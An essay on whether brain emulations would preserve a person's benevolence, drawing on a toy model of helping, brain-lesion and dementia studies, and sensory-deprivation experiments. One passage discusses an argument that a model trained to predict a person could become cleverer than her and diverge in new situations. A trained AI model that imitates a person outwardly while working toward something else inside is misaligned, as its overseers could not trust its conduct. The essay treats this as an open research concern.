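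Benevolence does little good over the years in a person who can't learn, but an emulation that can learn can also learn to care less. Engineers could leave learning out, so that the strengths of the connections stayed as they were at the scan. This would give the nurse's values some protection from experience. But if she heard on Monday that her charity had stopped delivering bed nets, she might forget by Tuesday and send the money anyway. She would still care about the children, but her concern would do little to help them.

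A poor copy might be a slightly different person, or no person at all. A contributor to the forum discussion *How good an emulation is required?* suspects that a brain might not work at all until the model includes most of what happens at a lower level. The contributor contrasts this with software that imitates old Nintendo consoles, where a rough imitation still runs all but a few games. Chip designers work hard to keep strange physical effects out of their chips, but there was no reason for evolution to keep them out of brains, so brains may depend on such effects far more.

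If this is right, it is reassuring about values, because bad copies would fail in obvious ways and nobody would trust them with anything. *Under what conditions would you upload* (2016) raises the less drastic possibility that the first uploads would be conscious but "seriously psychologically impaired", and unable to have a full range of experiences. People would presumably notice that too. An error would be more dangerous if it made the nurse a little less kind but left her speech, memory and intelligence as they were.

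### A copy that feels nothing

Mandelbaum also doubts whether a copy would be conscious, even if engineers reproduced every chemical effect on behaviour. The answer depends on what makes a mental state conscious. According to higher-order theories, a feeling is conscious if the person has a thought about it. According to global workspace theory, it is conscious if it is available to many other processes at once, such as speech, reasoning and movement. Both theories describe what a feeling does, so a computer could presumably have one. According to the biological theory, defended by the philosopher Ned Block, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of living brains, so a computer that did all the same work might feel nothing. Mandelbaum considers the biological theory a serious possibility but doesn't claim that it is true.

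He then suggests that wanting something involves feeling a certain way. If so, an upload without feelings might have no wants, and without wants it would do nothing. "Cognition without conation is just a spinning wheel connected to nothing," he writes, conation being the part of the mind that wants and strives. The upload might not even have beliefs, because many theories define a belief partly by how it combines with desires to produce action. People would be left with "giant calculators" that they could neither reason with nor motivate.

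This argument seems to prove too much about a faithful emulation. If engineers have reproduced everything in the nurse's brain that leads her to send money to the charity, the emulated nurse will send it too. Something in her will play the role that desire plays in the original, even if it feels different or like nothing at all. An upload that did nothing would obviously have failed as an emulation.

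The difficult case is a transcribed nurse who sends the money and looks for a better charity when the first one fails, but feels nothing. Some philosophers would deny that she cares about the children. If they are right, she has lost her values in an important sense, and may have lost everything that made her life worth living. The children would still get their bed nets, so for people deciding whether to trust her with power, small errors in what she does are a more pressing worry than whether she is conscious.

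### How much a small error could matter

A simple model gives some idea of how such errors might work. The numbers are invented, and nobody has found a single quantity in the brain that corresponds to warmth. Suppose that whether the nurse helps a stranger depends on her warmth towards the stranger and on the cost to herself:

log-odds of helping = warmth − cost

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that she helps divided by the chance that she doesn't. If she helps 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. So if the cost is 1, her warmth must be 2.386.

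Now suppose that the emulation reproduces the cost exactly but makes her warmth 10% too weak. Warmth falls to 2.147, the log-odds fall to 1.147, and she helps about 76% of the time. The same calculation for larger errors, and for favours that cost her nothing or cost her a great deal, gives these results:

| Warmth in the copy | Helps when cost is 0 | Helps when cost is 1 | Helps when cost is 3 |
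|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 92% | 80% | 35% |
| 10% too weak | 90% | 76% | 30% |
| 30% too weak | 84% | 66% | 21% |
| 50% too weak | 77% | 55% | 14% |

In this model, a moderate error leaves a kind person less kind but not cruel. Even with her warmth halved, the nurse still helps more often than not when the cost is 1. But her helping falls proportionally more at higher costs, by about a sixth when the cost is zero and by well over half when it is very high. Acquaintances who saw only her small favours would underestimate how much warmth she had lost.

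A small error would also be hard to detect. Given a hundred chances to help at a cost of 1, the original nurse would help about 80 times, but luck alone would often move that count by about four either way. A copy with warmth 10% too weak would average 76. Nobody could reliably tell the two apart with a hundred observations of each, and even that many would be hard to collect for the original.

Copying errors needn't make a person worse. If the emulation copied the nurse's warmth exactly but halved the weight she gives to the burden on herself, she would help about 87% of the time, more often than the original. If it weakened both equally, she would help 67% of the time. The effect therefore depends a good deal on which brain signals the copy gets wrong, which a general accuracy score would not measure. A model could reproduce 99% of a brain's activity and still have most of its errors in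 the circuits that respond to other people's pain. Evidence from brain injuries suggests that damage in particular places can alter conduct while leaving intelligence largely intact.

### Filling the gaps by training

Engineers will not be able to measure everything, and they may be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. They could put adjustable components wherever data were missing, then train the whole model until it talked, remembered and solved problems as a person does. Zanichelli and colleagues think that, given plenty of recordings, models with very few assumptions about biology could at least in theory work well for small animals whose brains vary little.

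One objection to doing this with a human brain is that finding a component that works is much easier than finding the one the person had. Many learning rules would let an emulation pick up a new language, but the nurse's brain uses a particular set, which also governs how she gets used to other people's suffering and whether she forgives an insult. Training that rewards a model for being capable does not specifically push it to match her in those respects. Training it to imitate her would help, but the model could roughly reproduce her outward behaviour while working quite differently inside.

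The result might be a mind that was just like a human for about thirty seconds and then slowly diverged as its inhuman learning rules changed it. Each trained component would make it more capable but weaken the main reason for trusting it, which was that its workings came from a person.

The model of helping can show how slow this might be. Suppose the nurse's warmth is exactly right when she wakes, but a slightly wrong learning rule removes 0.1% of her remaining warmth each day. At the end of her first day she still helps about 80% of the time. After a year she helps 66% of the time. By the 999,999th minute her warmth has halved and she helps 55% of the time. Nobody has edited her and nothing terrible has happened to her. She had the wrong learning rule from the start, so this is a failure of copying, even though it took almost two years to become serious.

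Brunton's fly walked despite having a worm's brain, because training made up for the mismatch. A human emulation with many trained parts could likewise pass every test its makers had trained it on, and they would not know how much of its performance came from the person they had scanned.

Engineers could reduce the risk by training the missing parts to match recordings of real neurons, so that the model had to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. But the recordings made during human brain surgery last only minutes, which is too short to check a change that takes months. Animal recordings can last longer, and the basic rules of learning may be similar across mammals, but no one knows whether the shared rules include the ones that matter for human kindness.

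The critic who made the thirty-second objection opposes emulation research, mainly for fear that AI companies would exploit partial models of the brain long before anyone finished a whole one. But the critic also thinks that a true and complete emulation of a human would probably be worth its risks, and would want more or less what people want. The critic therefore roughly accepts the four-premise argument for a faithful copy, but doubts that the research would produce one.

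### Copies made from words and behaviour

A statistical copy would be made entirely by training a model on data about a person. *3. Uploading* counts such a model as an upload with human desires if it has learned enough about the individual, perhaps after learning about humans in general, and adds, "The technical details don't really matter much." This may be true by definition of a model that behaves as the person would in every possible situation. But the details matter a great deal for any model that somebody could actually train, because they determine what it does in situations its training didn't cover.

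*Alignment as uploading with more steps* takes the problem more seriously, although its author hopes to solve it. It proposes training a program to imitate a person so well that it becomes, in effect, an emulation. The post discusses an argument of Yudkowsky's against this. Predicting the nurse is harder than behaving like her, because a predictor has to work out how likely each of her possible actions is, while an imitator only has to produce one thing she might do next. Prediction can therefore take more intelligence than the nurse has. Since training usually rewards prediction, it might produce something cleverer than the nurse that models her from the outside, and nobody could count on it to keep acting like her in new situations.

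*Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts this argument but suggests that engineers could get round it by making prediction easier. They could give the program recordings from the person's brain, using older and older recordings as training went on so that it could not just read off a decision the person had already made. They should also train it from scratch, because a large existing model might already be much cleverer than the person. Both suggestions would make the copy less purely statistical. A commenter on the paper was still sceptical, because machine learning systems are notorious for failing in cases unlike their training data.

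Even perfect agreement on every recorded case would leave the person's motives uncertain. Suppose that a third influence belongs in the model of helping, the wish to look good, which counts only when somebody is watching:

log-odds of helping = warmth + wish to look good − cost

The nurse has a warmth of 2.386 and no wish to look good. Her colleague has no warmth and a wish to look good of 2.386. On a busy ward, where somebody is always watching and the cost of helping is 1, each of them helps 80% of the time. In interviews both say they care about their patients, and the colleague may sincerely believe it. A program trained on their shifts and interviews could not distinguish the kind one from the other. If each came across a stranger in trouble on an empty road, the nurse would still help 80% of the time, but her colleague would help 27% of the time.

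Records of another thousand shifts on the ward would not help the program tell the two apart, because the nurse's warmth and her colleague's wish to look good would still produce the same behaviour there. The program would need records of what they do when they believe nobody is watching, and few exist. Without them, it might assume that both act as people in general do, and so underrate the nurse and overrate her colleague. Moral questionnaires have the same weakness, because a model that reproduces all the nurse's answers has matched only what she says about herself, and her colleague might have given the same answers.

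A faithful emulation would avoid this difficulty, since engineers would copy everything, including the nurse's warmth and her colleague's vanity, without having to tell the two apart. The difficulty would return if engineers used trained components to replace circuits that affect a person's motives. Nobody knows exactly which circuits those are, so engineers could not be sure that they had not replaced any of them.

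## What brain injury and dementia show about moral character

An injured brain can resemble a faulty copy. The patient may still talk, remember and recognise friends even though a circuit that used to influence their conduct no longer works. Neurologists have described such people since the nineteenth century. We can learn something from their cases about which faults change how people treat each other and whether anyone would notice, but not about whether engineers would make the same kind of fault.

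Many of the cases involve the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC, which is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

### Phineas Gage and his legend

In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, and destroyed much of his left frontal lobe. He lived for almost twelve more years. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage had been capable and well liked but became fitful, profane and impatient with advice. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", and the railway refused to rehire him as foreman.

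Later writers portrayed Gage as a drunk and a drifter who could never hold a job, but the psychologist Malcolm Macmillan traced the story to its sources and found very little to support it. First-hand descriptions of Gage's behaviour after the accident are short, and Harlow published the fullest one only in 1868, eight years after Gage died. Gage had spent about seven years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which required him to look after horses, keep to a timetable and get on with passengers. Macmillan thought the worst of the changes had probably faded after a few years.

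Even if Harlow's account is accurate, it is mostly about Gage's manners and reliability. Gage's mother also told Harlow that Gage used to entertain his nephews and nieces with tall stories about his adventures, and that he was very fond of children and animals. Gage's case, the best known in the field, is therefore poor evidence that an injury can remove someone's concern for others.

### Patients who knew better

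Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a much better documented patient, known as EVR, in 1985. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour along with parts of both his frontal lobes, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). His IQ afterwards was well above average, but he lost his savings in a business with a man others had warned him about, then lost several jobs and divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant. In later tests, he could say what people ought to do in awkward social situations, and he reasoned about moral problems at least as well as most adults.

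Damasio came to think that such patients lack the bodily feelings that normally guide choices. Whatever the explanation, EVR still knew how to behave but could no longer use that knowledge. He mostly harmed himself, though, so he is a clearer example of bad judgement than of lost benevolence.

Frontotemporal dementia provides closer examples. The disease gradually kills cells in the frontal and temporal lobes. Its behavioural form usually changes conduct first, while memory often remains intact for some time. Mendez, a neurologist, described four patients with frontotemporal dementia who broke the law. They understood what they were doing and what might happen to them, but "did not feel sufficiently concerned to be deterred". He attributes this to a combination of damage to the vmPFC, which alters moral feelings, damage to the right temporal lobe, which reduces empathy, and damage to the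 part of the brain just above the eyes, which weakens self-restraint.

Such conduct is fairly common in this disease. In a 2015 study, Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco. They found that 37% of patients with behavioural frontotemporal dementia had begun committing crimes during their illness, compared with 8% of those with Alzheimer's disease. Many of the offences were minor, such as shoplifting or traffic violations, and the records may have missed some, but the difference between the two diseases is large.

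A transcribed nurse with a fault like this might give excellent answers in an interview about her duties to poor children and then stop sending the money. Psychological tests might not reveal the problem either. Meyers, Berman and colleagues (1992), in *Acquired antisocial personality disorder associated with unilateral left orbital frontal lobe damage*, describe a patient whose conduct became antisocial after surgeons removed a pituitary tumour. The change was obvious to friends, family and medical staff, but formal tests of thinking and personality showed nothing wrong.

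Hospitals can miss such changes too. Cohen (1999) describes a man who had worked for ten years as a test driver at a car factory and had never been in trouble. At 33 he had surgery for a burst blood vessel in the brain, and a month later the hospital discharged him, apparently well. When he was 51, his wife asked a neurology department for advice because he was in prison for car robbery.

### Moral judgement after injury

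People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) can state moral rules, but many apply them unusually. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain and to two comparison groups, one with other brain injuries and one with none. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill anyone they find, and a baby starts to cry. Participants had to judge whether it is right to smother the baby to save everyone else. The vmPFC patients approved of such acts more often than either comparison group. But like the other groups, they rejected acts that served only a selfish purpose, such as getting rid of an unwanted baby.

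Six patients is a very small sample, but other researchers have found much the same thing. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a paper on people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, lists ten studies that found this pattern in patients with vmPFC damage, frontal head injuries or frontotemporal dementia. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that the vmPFC patients also decide faster than other people and show weaker forms of the skin changes that normally accompany emotion.

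It is hard to say whether such answers are less benevolent, since someone who cared intensely about every villager might also smother the baby. The weak skin response suggests that the patients mind harming the baby less, but their behavior in the ultimatum game complicates this explanation. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, although they lose money by doing so. They do not seem to have lost their emotions and now just calculate the best outcome.

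The money game also involved real decisions. In the dilemmas, patients only said what somebody ought to do, and nobody knows whether any of them would really smother a baby, so their answers are evidence about judgement and only indirectly about conduct.

Liane Young and colleagues found another unusual pattern in 2010, in nine patients with vmPFC damage. In one kind of story, a woman puts a powder in her friend's coffee, believing it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Most people condemn her, but the patients judged such failed attempts to harm, including attempted murder, more acceptable than other people did. According to the review of lesion studies, these patients tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect intentions.

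It is roughly true that knowledge of right and wrong can outlast the disposition to act on it, but "knowledge" here mostly means familiar rules, which EVR could recite as well as anyone. The patients' judgement was less reliable when they had to decide how much an intention mattered or weigh one harm against another. An emulation would probably face many unfamiliar moral questions, such as whether it may pause a copy of itself without asking, and knowing the old rules might not help much.

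### Damage in infancy

People injured very early seem to lack knowledge of moral rules as well. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults in their early twenties who had suffered prefrontal damage before 16 months of age. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they stole, lied and showed little remorse. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, focusing mostly on avoiding punishment.

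In one of a few similar cases, doctors in Louisville first examined a young man known as JP in 1933, when he was twenty. He had massive prefrontal damage from early in life, and as a boy he had wandered off and compulsively stolen cars. Boes (2011) describes a 14-year-old boy with a malformed vmPFC, and notes that early damage causes problems like those caused by adult injury, but more severe. According to the review *The neurobiology of moral sense*, attempts to correct the behaviour of people injured early repeatedly fail.

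One plausible explanation is that children learn moral rules partly by feeling bad when they hurt someone or get into trouble. A child who doesn't feel this may never learn the rules properly, whereas an adult who stops feeling it has already learned them. This is still a guess because there are so few cases, and the early injuries may also have been worse in other ways.

An emulation of an adult would start with the adult's moral education, so a fault in this region would probably make it more like EVR than JP at first. But it might run for a very long time in circumstances the original never knew. If it had to learn from experience how to treat other emulations, the same fault could impair that learning, and it might come to treat them much as the patients injured in infancy treated other people.

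### A tumour that came back

In most of these cases the damage is permanent, so nobody can check whether the patient's conduct would return to normal without it. Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, neurologists at the University of Virginia, were able to check this in one patient, whose case is described in CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*. He was a schoolteacher of about forty who, by his own account, had no abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. In 2000 he began to collect pornography, much of it involving children. He made advances towards his young stepdaughter, and his wife called the police. After his conviction he failed a treatment programme because he kept asking people for sex.

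The day before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache. A scan showed a tumour the size of an egg pressing on his right frontal lobe. Surgeons removed it, and his behaviour improved enough that he finished another programme and eventually moved back in with his family. About a year later the tumour had partly grown back, and he had started collecting pornography again. After a second operation the urges subsided.

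Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, call one event a difference-maker for another if the second would not have happened without the first. The tumour probably meets that test. The treatment programme or the threat of prison might explain the first recovery, but neither explains why he relapsed when the tumour grew back. Pernu and Elzein also warn that, because all behaviour has some basis in the brain, finding one for a crime does not show that anything was wrong with the brain.

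It is less clear what the tumour changed. Swerdlow said the man knew he was doing wrong. Burns thought the tumour might have released urges he already had, but said nobody could be sure. In *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, Joyal (2023) reviews 64 cases in which sexual offending against children followed brain damage, and argues that they look more like general impulsivity or a heightened sex drive than a real change in sexual interests. If that is true of the schoolteacher, he may have kept his values and lost much of his ability to act on them, though he was dangerous to a child either way.

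A copying fault that weakened restraint could similarly expose impulses that the original person had always controlled. The people who chose that person for emulation could not have seen those impulses.

The schoolteacher's recovery is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that whatever had kept him decent before the tumour was still in his brain and worked again once the pressure was removed. But if a destructive scan failed to record it, it could not be recovered, because the scan would have destroyed the brain.

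### What families notice

Relatives knew these patients before the injury, while doctors often meet them only afterward. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses and partners, who had a family member with one of three diseases: frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral conduct; Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory at first; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of the muscles. The respondents described people they lived with or knew well, whereas the pair's 2014 surveys were about imaginary pills and transplants.

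The table gives the average answers.

| | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 58 | 114 | 76 |
| Patient is still the same person underneath (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Respondent still knows who the patient is (1–5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Patient seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Depth of the change (0–100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
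| Illness impairs daily life (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The diseases disrupted daily life to a similar degree, so severity alone doesn't explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed. Respondents also rated changes in 15 moral traits, including honesty, generosity and compassion, and in 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as curiosity and humour. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted the feeling that the patient was no longer the same person, with the other changes held constant. On a standardised scale, the estimate was 0.73 for moral change, 0.15 for trouble with language, and almost zero for both memory loss and change in the non-moral traits.

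The result for memory is less certain than it looks. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the Alzheimer's patients alone, with more detailed questions about memory, moral change scored about 0.5 and memory loss 0.28. The figure for memory loss is not statistically significant (p = 0.097), and they conclude that memory loss has no measurable impact. But with only 114 respondents, the data are also compatible with a moderate impact.

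The same relatives also supplied both sets of ratings. A woman who feels she has lost her husband may therefore describe him as less loyal or honest than he is. The study measured how much patients seemed to have changed as people, which is slightly different from whether memory loss affects moral character.

People with severe amnesia provide more direct evidence. In 1953 a surgeon tried to treat Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories, from both sides of his brain. Afterwards, Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events. Researchers who worked with him for decades, until his death in 2008, described him as courteous and patient. He often told them he hoped that what they learned from him would help other people. His sheltered life gave him little opportunity to do harm, but nothing suggests that he lost his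 kindness along with his memory.

Amnesia may still affect moral judgement. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to patients whose damage was confined to the hippocampus. These patients approved of harming one person to save several less often than healthy people did, whereas patients with vmPFC damage approve more often. The hippocampal patients also showed stronger emotional arousal.

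Severe memory loss often seems to spare moral character, and moral character can deteriorate while memory is still good. Someone meeting a friend who had been copied into a computer would probably begin by asking about things they had done together. Correct answers would be good evidence that the scan had captured the friend's memories, but weak evidence that the friend was still kind.

### Looking for the places that matter

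If damage to a few parts of the brain is especially likely to change moral conduct, engineers would need to copy those parts most carefully. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) looked for such parts by collecting 17 published cases in which a previously normal person began committing crimes after a brain lesion (a localised area of damage). The lesions were in several parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and no region was damaged in all 17 cases.

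They then used a method called lesion network mapping to find what each damaged area is normally connected to. Researchers trace a patient's lesion from a published image onto a standard map of the brain, then use scans of healthy people at rest to find the regions where activity rises and falls with activity at the lesion site. They then compare the results across patients. All 17 lesions were connected to the same network, as were the lesions in 23 further cases where it was less certain that the damage came before the crimes. The network includes regions involved in moral judgement, in weighing the value of options and in understanding other people's thoughts, but not those involved in empathy or cognitive control.

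A more recent study, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026), complicates this account. It found 61 published cases in which a lesion seemed to have caused aggression or related behaviour. When the researchers mapped the lesions' connections using data from 1,000 healthy young adults, the cases fell into two groups. In 14 patients, the lesions were connected to a network around the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in motivation. In the other 47, they were connected to a network around the vmPFC, which Miller and colleagues associate with weak inhibition. Raters who read the case reports found no clear difference in temper, remorse or impulsiveness between the groups.

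The vmPFC network closely resembled the crime network found earlier by Darby and colleagues, but the two studies are not independent, because 29 of the 61 patients had also been in the earlier one. Twenty-five of the 47 patients in the vmPFC group had committed crimes, compared with 5 of the 14 in the other group. This difference is hard to interpret because it could easily be due to chance, and 11 of the 61 patients were included only because their reported crimes were violent.

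The studies also suggest different explanations. Darby and colleagues found that their network did not include regions for cognitive control, while Miller and colleagues, who include Darby, think poor self-control probably leads the vmPFC group into trouble. Failed moral judgement and failed restraint would be different problems in a benevolent person, but researchers can't yet distinguish them using the lesion maps.

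Damage to the connections between brain regions may matter as much as damage to the regions themselves. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on a study that compared 17 people who began committing crimes after a brain lesion with 706 people whose lesions caused other symptoms. The study found that damage to white matter, the long fibres that link distant parts of the brain, was important. The 17 people are probably the same ones that Darby and colleagues studied, so this is mostly a new analysis of existing cases.

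It is also easy to underestimate how much damage it takes to change someone's moral character. EVR lost large parts of both frontal lobes. The schoolteacher's tumour was about the size of an egg, or roughly 4% of the brain's volume, and a neurosurgeon told CBS News that even tumours that make people apathetic or forgetful are usually extensive. Miller and colleagues note that 21 of the 47 patients in the vmPFC group had damage on both sides of the brain, which might mean that it takes a lot of damage there to produce a noticeable change. Location matters a great deal, but few of these injuries were small compared with the errors that would worry a careful engineer.

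### The patients nobody wrote about

Doctors publish cases that surprise them. Suppose 1,000 people have lesions connected to the network that Darby and colleagues found, and ten of them turn to crime. If only those ten appear in journals, every offender in the literature will have a lesion connected to the network, and readers will not know about the other 990 people. These figures are invented, but the real pattern seems similar. In *Searching for the neural causes of criminal behavior*, a commentary on Darby and colleagues' 2018 study, Adolphs (2018) says that only a small fraction of patients become criminals, wherever the lesion is. Michael Fox, who worked on the study, told Harvard Gazette (2017) that its ability to predict behaviour was still unknown.

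Several scientists raised further doubts in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*. Graeme Fairchild, a psychologist, pointed out that people who drive drunk or get into fights are more likely both to injure their brains and to break the law, so a brain injury may not be the cause of a later crime. Seena Fazel, a forensic psychiatrist, had reviewed 35 studies of violence, with 1,288 participants. The most common finding was that violent people had as much grey matter as anyone else, including in the frontal and temporal lobes. This does not rule out that lesions make a few people violent, since most violent people presumably have no lesion.

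Studies that don't depend on striking cases do find some effect. The neuropsychologist Huw Williams said that high-quality studies usually find that people who have had a brain injury are about twice as likely as others to commit crimes. That increase is worrying in a society where head injuries are common, but most injured people don't offend.

This is only partly reassuring about emulation, because crime is a crude measure of character. If a head injury made the nurse stop caring whether children in other countries lived, she would not be breaking any law, and she would not appear in any study of criminal behaviour. Her husband might notice the change, or he might just be glad that they had more money to spend.

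### Copying errors compared with lesions

A lesion destroys one area and leaves the rest much as it was, whereas copying errors might be spread across the whole brain. Suppose the nurse's warmth towards strangers is the sum of a hundred equal contributions from different circuits. If a lesion destroys ten of them, she loses 10% of her warmth. If a scan instead copies all hundred, each with an independent error of typically 30% in either direction, most of the errors cancel out and her total warmth is typically off by only about 3%.

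But the errors might not be independent. If engineers misjudged a receptor that all hundred circuits use, every circuit's contribution could be 30% too weak, and the nurse would lose three times as much warmth as she did from the lesion. We can learn little about such faults from brain injuries, and probably more from drugs, which can act on the same receptor throughout the brain.

Lesion patients differ from emulations in other ways too. A living brain can partly adapt to an injury over months or years, as Gage's may have done, while an emulation could do so only if it reproduced the brain's learning rules accurately. Brain injuries also often lead to the loss of a job or marriage, and either loss could make a person bitter, apart from any direct effect of the damage.

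Brain injury can also make people more generous. In 2014 Rafael Ferreira-Garcia and colleagues described a 49-year-old man who became excessively and persistently generous after bleeding deep in the left side of his brain. They thought his giving resembled a disorder of impulse control, and that disinhibition, mania or depression did not explain it. It is doubtful whether he had become more benevolent, since a compulsion to give is not the same as concern for the recipients. Still, the medical literature probably under-represents changes for the better, because someone who became a little kinder after a stroke would have no reason to see a doctor about it.

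## What sensory deprivation does to a mind

An emulation could have every circuit intact but receive no sensory signals, whereas a brain injury destroys part of the brain and usually leaves the senses working. This might happen to an emulation if engineers started the brain model before the simulated body was ready, or if the connection between the two broke.

No human has ever been as isolated as an emulation without inputs would be. People in a dark, silent room still feel the mattress, the weight of their arms and the movement of their ribs. In *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, a review of two decades of isolation experiments, Zubek (1972) points out that even the strictest methods leave some touch and the sounds of the subject's own heart and breathing. Subjects can also hum, scratch an itch or ask to come out, and their retinas keep sending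 signals to the brain even in total darkness. An emulation without inputs would have none of this. It would be more like a person who had lost every nerve leading to the brain, including both optic nerves, than a person with closed eyes.

The experiments therefore tell us about a milder isolation, which lasted hours or days, in people who kept their bodies and could usually leave.

### Paid to lie still

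Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University, proposed the best-known experiments in 1950, at a secret meeting where intelligence and defence officials were discussing brainwashing. Williams (2019) recounts in *On ‘modified human agents’* that Hebb suggested cutting off a person's perception might make them "susceptible to the implantation of new or different ideas". Canada's Defence Research Board gave him $10,000 a year for the research. Hebb wanted to know, in part, whether isolation could change what someone believes, though people mostly remember the experiments for the hallucinations.

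Bexton, Heron and Scott, who worked with Hebb, published the first results in 1954. They paid students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small soundproof room. Frosted goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs reached past the students' fingertips, and the drone of a fan covered other sounds. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, some students gave up after a day despite the pay, and the most determined lasted six days.

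Students said they could not concentrate or think clearly. They did badly at anagrams, number problems and tests of verbal fluency, though they could repeat strings of digits as well as before. About two-thirds saw lights or geometric patterns, and the other third saw more complex scenes, which they often could not stop. One watched a giant set of false teeth float down a river on a raft. Another felt pellets hit his arm when a small rocket ship fired at him. After leaving isolation, students saw walls bulge and people grow and shrink. Some of these distortions lasted 24 hours after six days of isolation.

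### Deeper and longer isolation

John Lilly, a neurophysiologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, visited Hebb's laboratory in the early 1950s and then devised a stricter method. The subject, naked except for an opaque mask, stayed in a large tank of slowly flowing water at about 34.5°C and tried not to move at all. The tank removed more sensation than any other method, and for that reason nobody could stand it for more than about eight hours, so the results cover only the first few hours of deprivation.

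John Zubek, who wrote the 1972 review, used less severe conditions so that he could isolate people for longer. From 1959, he and his colleagues at the University of Manitoba kept volunteers alone for one to fourteen days under a translucent dome inside a soundproof chamber, passing food and tests through a double trapdoor in the floor. They used darkness and silence in some experiments and constant, formless light and noise in others, as Hebb's group had done.

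Later studies did not reproduce some of the most alarming McGill results. Even after fourteen days of formless light and noise, the world looked normal to Zubek's volunteers when they came out, and researchers in several other countries reported the same. Zubek had no good explanation for the difference, but he thought it probably came from an unusual combination of the McGill procedure and the students' personalities and motives.

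The reported rate of hallucinations depended largely on what researchers counted as one. In one study of 71 people who spent three days in sensory deprivation, 74% saw lights, spots, patterns or objects, 23% saw images they could not control, and 2% saw images they could not control that also seemed real, at least at first. A transcribed person without sight might therefore see many images but rarely believe they were real.

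The largest experiment of the period supports the same conclusion. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) describes work for the US Army in which 401 of 551 soldiers volunteered to spend four days alone in a dark, soundproof cubicle. The researchers randomly assigned 176 of the volunteers to the cubicles and compared them with an equal number who lived almost normally on the base. The isolated men often reported vivid images, but the others reported equally vivid ones after a short time in the dark.

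The isolation still distressed the soldiers. More than a third asked to come out early. Some became afraid something terrible would happen to them, and a few thought someone was hiding in the room. Afterwards, only half said they would volunteer again, compared with seven in eight of the men who had stayed outside. Army doctors had excluded anyone with a psychiatric history, so an ordinary group might well have found it harder.

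### Which kinds of thinking suffer

Formless light and noise impaired thinking more than darkness and silence did. After seven days of light and noise, Zubek's volunteers did worse on tests of arithmetic, verbal fluency and abstract reasoning, and on several others. Other volunteers took the same tests after seven days of darkness and silence, and did worse only at remembering and recognising nonsense syllables.

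Some abilities even improved. The soldiers in the dark cubicles did better than their comparison group at simple tasks, such as listening for a signal, and worse at complex ones. Peter Suedfeld, a psychologist who ran many of these experiments, found the same contrast. After a day of sensory deprivation, people made up stories that were at least a third shorter than before. But they remembered meaningful material better. Their memory for it was best after 24 hours and had declined by 36.

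Suedfeld's explanation was that isolation makes people crave stimulation, and that this craving works like a strong drive. A strong drive helps with well-practised tasks that have one right answer but interferes with open-ended ones. Zubek noted that the theory doesn't account for the length or type of isolation. Even so, it fits a confusing set of results fairly well.

If it is right, an isolated emulation might recite familiar moral rules perfectly but handle an unfamiliar moral problem badly, rather like the brain-injured patients who could say what people ought to do. The likeness may be superficial, because the patients had permanently lost tissue, whereas the volunteers' thinking was generally worse during isolation than just after it.

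### Ghosts and Turks

The findings most relevant to values concern persuasion. The McGill students could choose to hear recordings that argued for the existence of ghosts, telepathy and other psychic phenomena. Their belief in such things increased, and the change was still present two weeks later. Some, unlike the students in the comparison group, borrowed library books on psychical research. Others said they were afraid of ghosts late at night, and one tried to use telepathy at poker. Hebb and his students wrote that only the effects of the recordings showed signs of lasting beyond the experiment.

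Suedfeld and Myers separately tried to change attitudes to Turks. According to Zubek, people who heard favourable propaganda during sensory deprivation came to view Turks significantly more positively. People who scored lower on intelligence changed more, as did those who tended to think in concrete rather than abstract terms. Myers and colleagues also found that propaganda worked on the less intelligent of their isolated soldiers. All the soldiers were in roughly the top 40% of the army in intelligence, so susceptibility to propaganda during isolation isn't confined to people of low ability.

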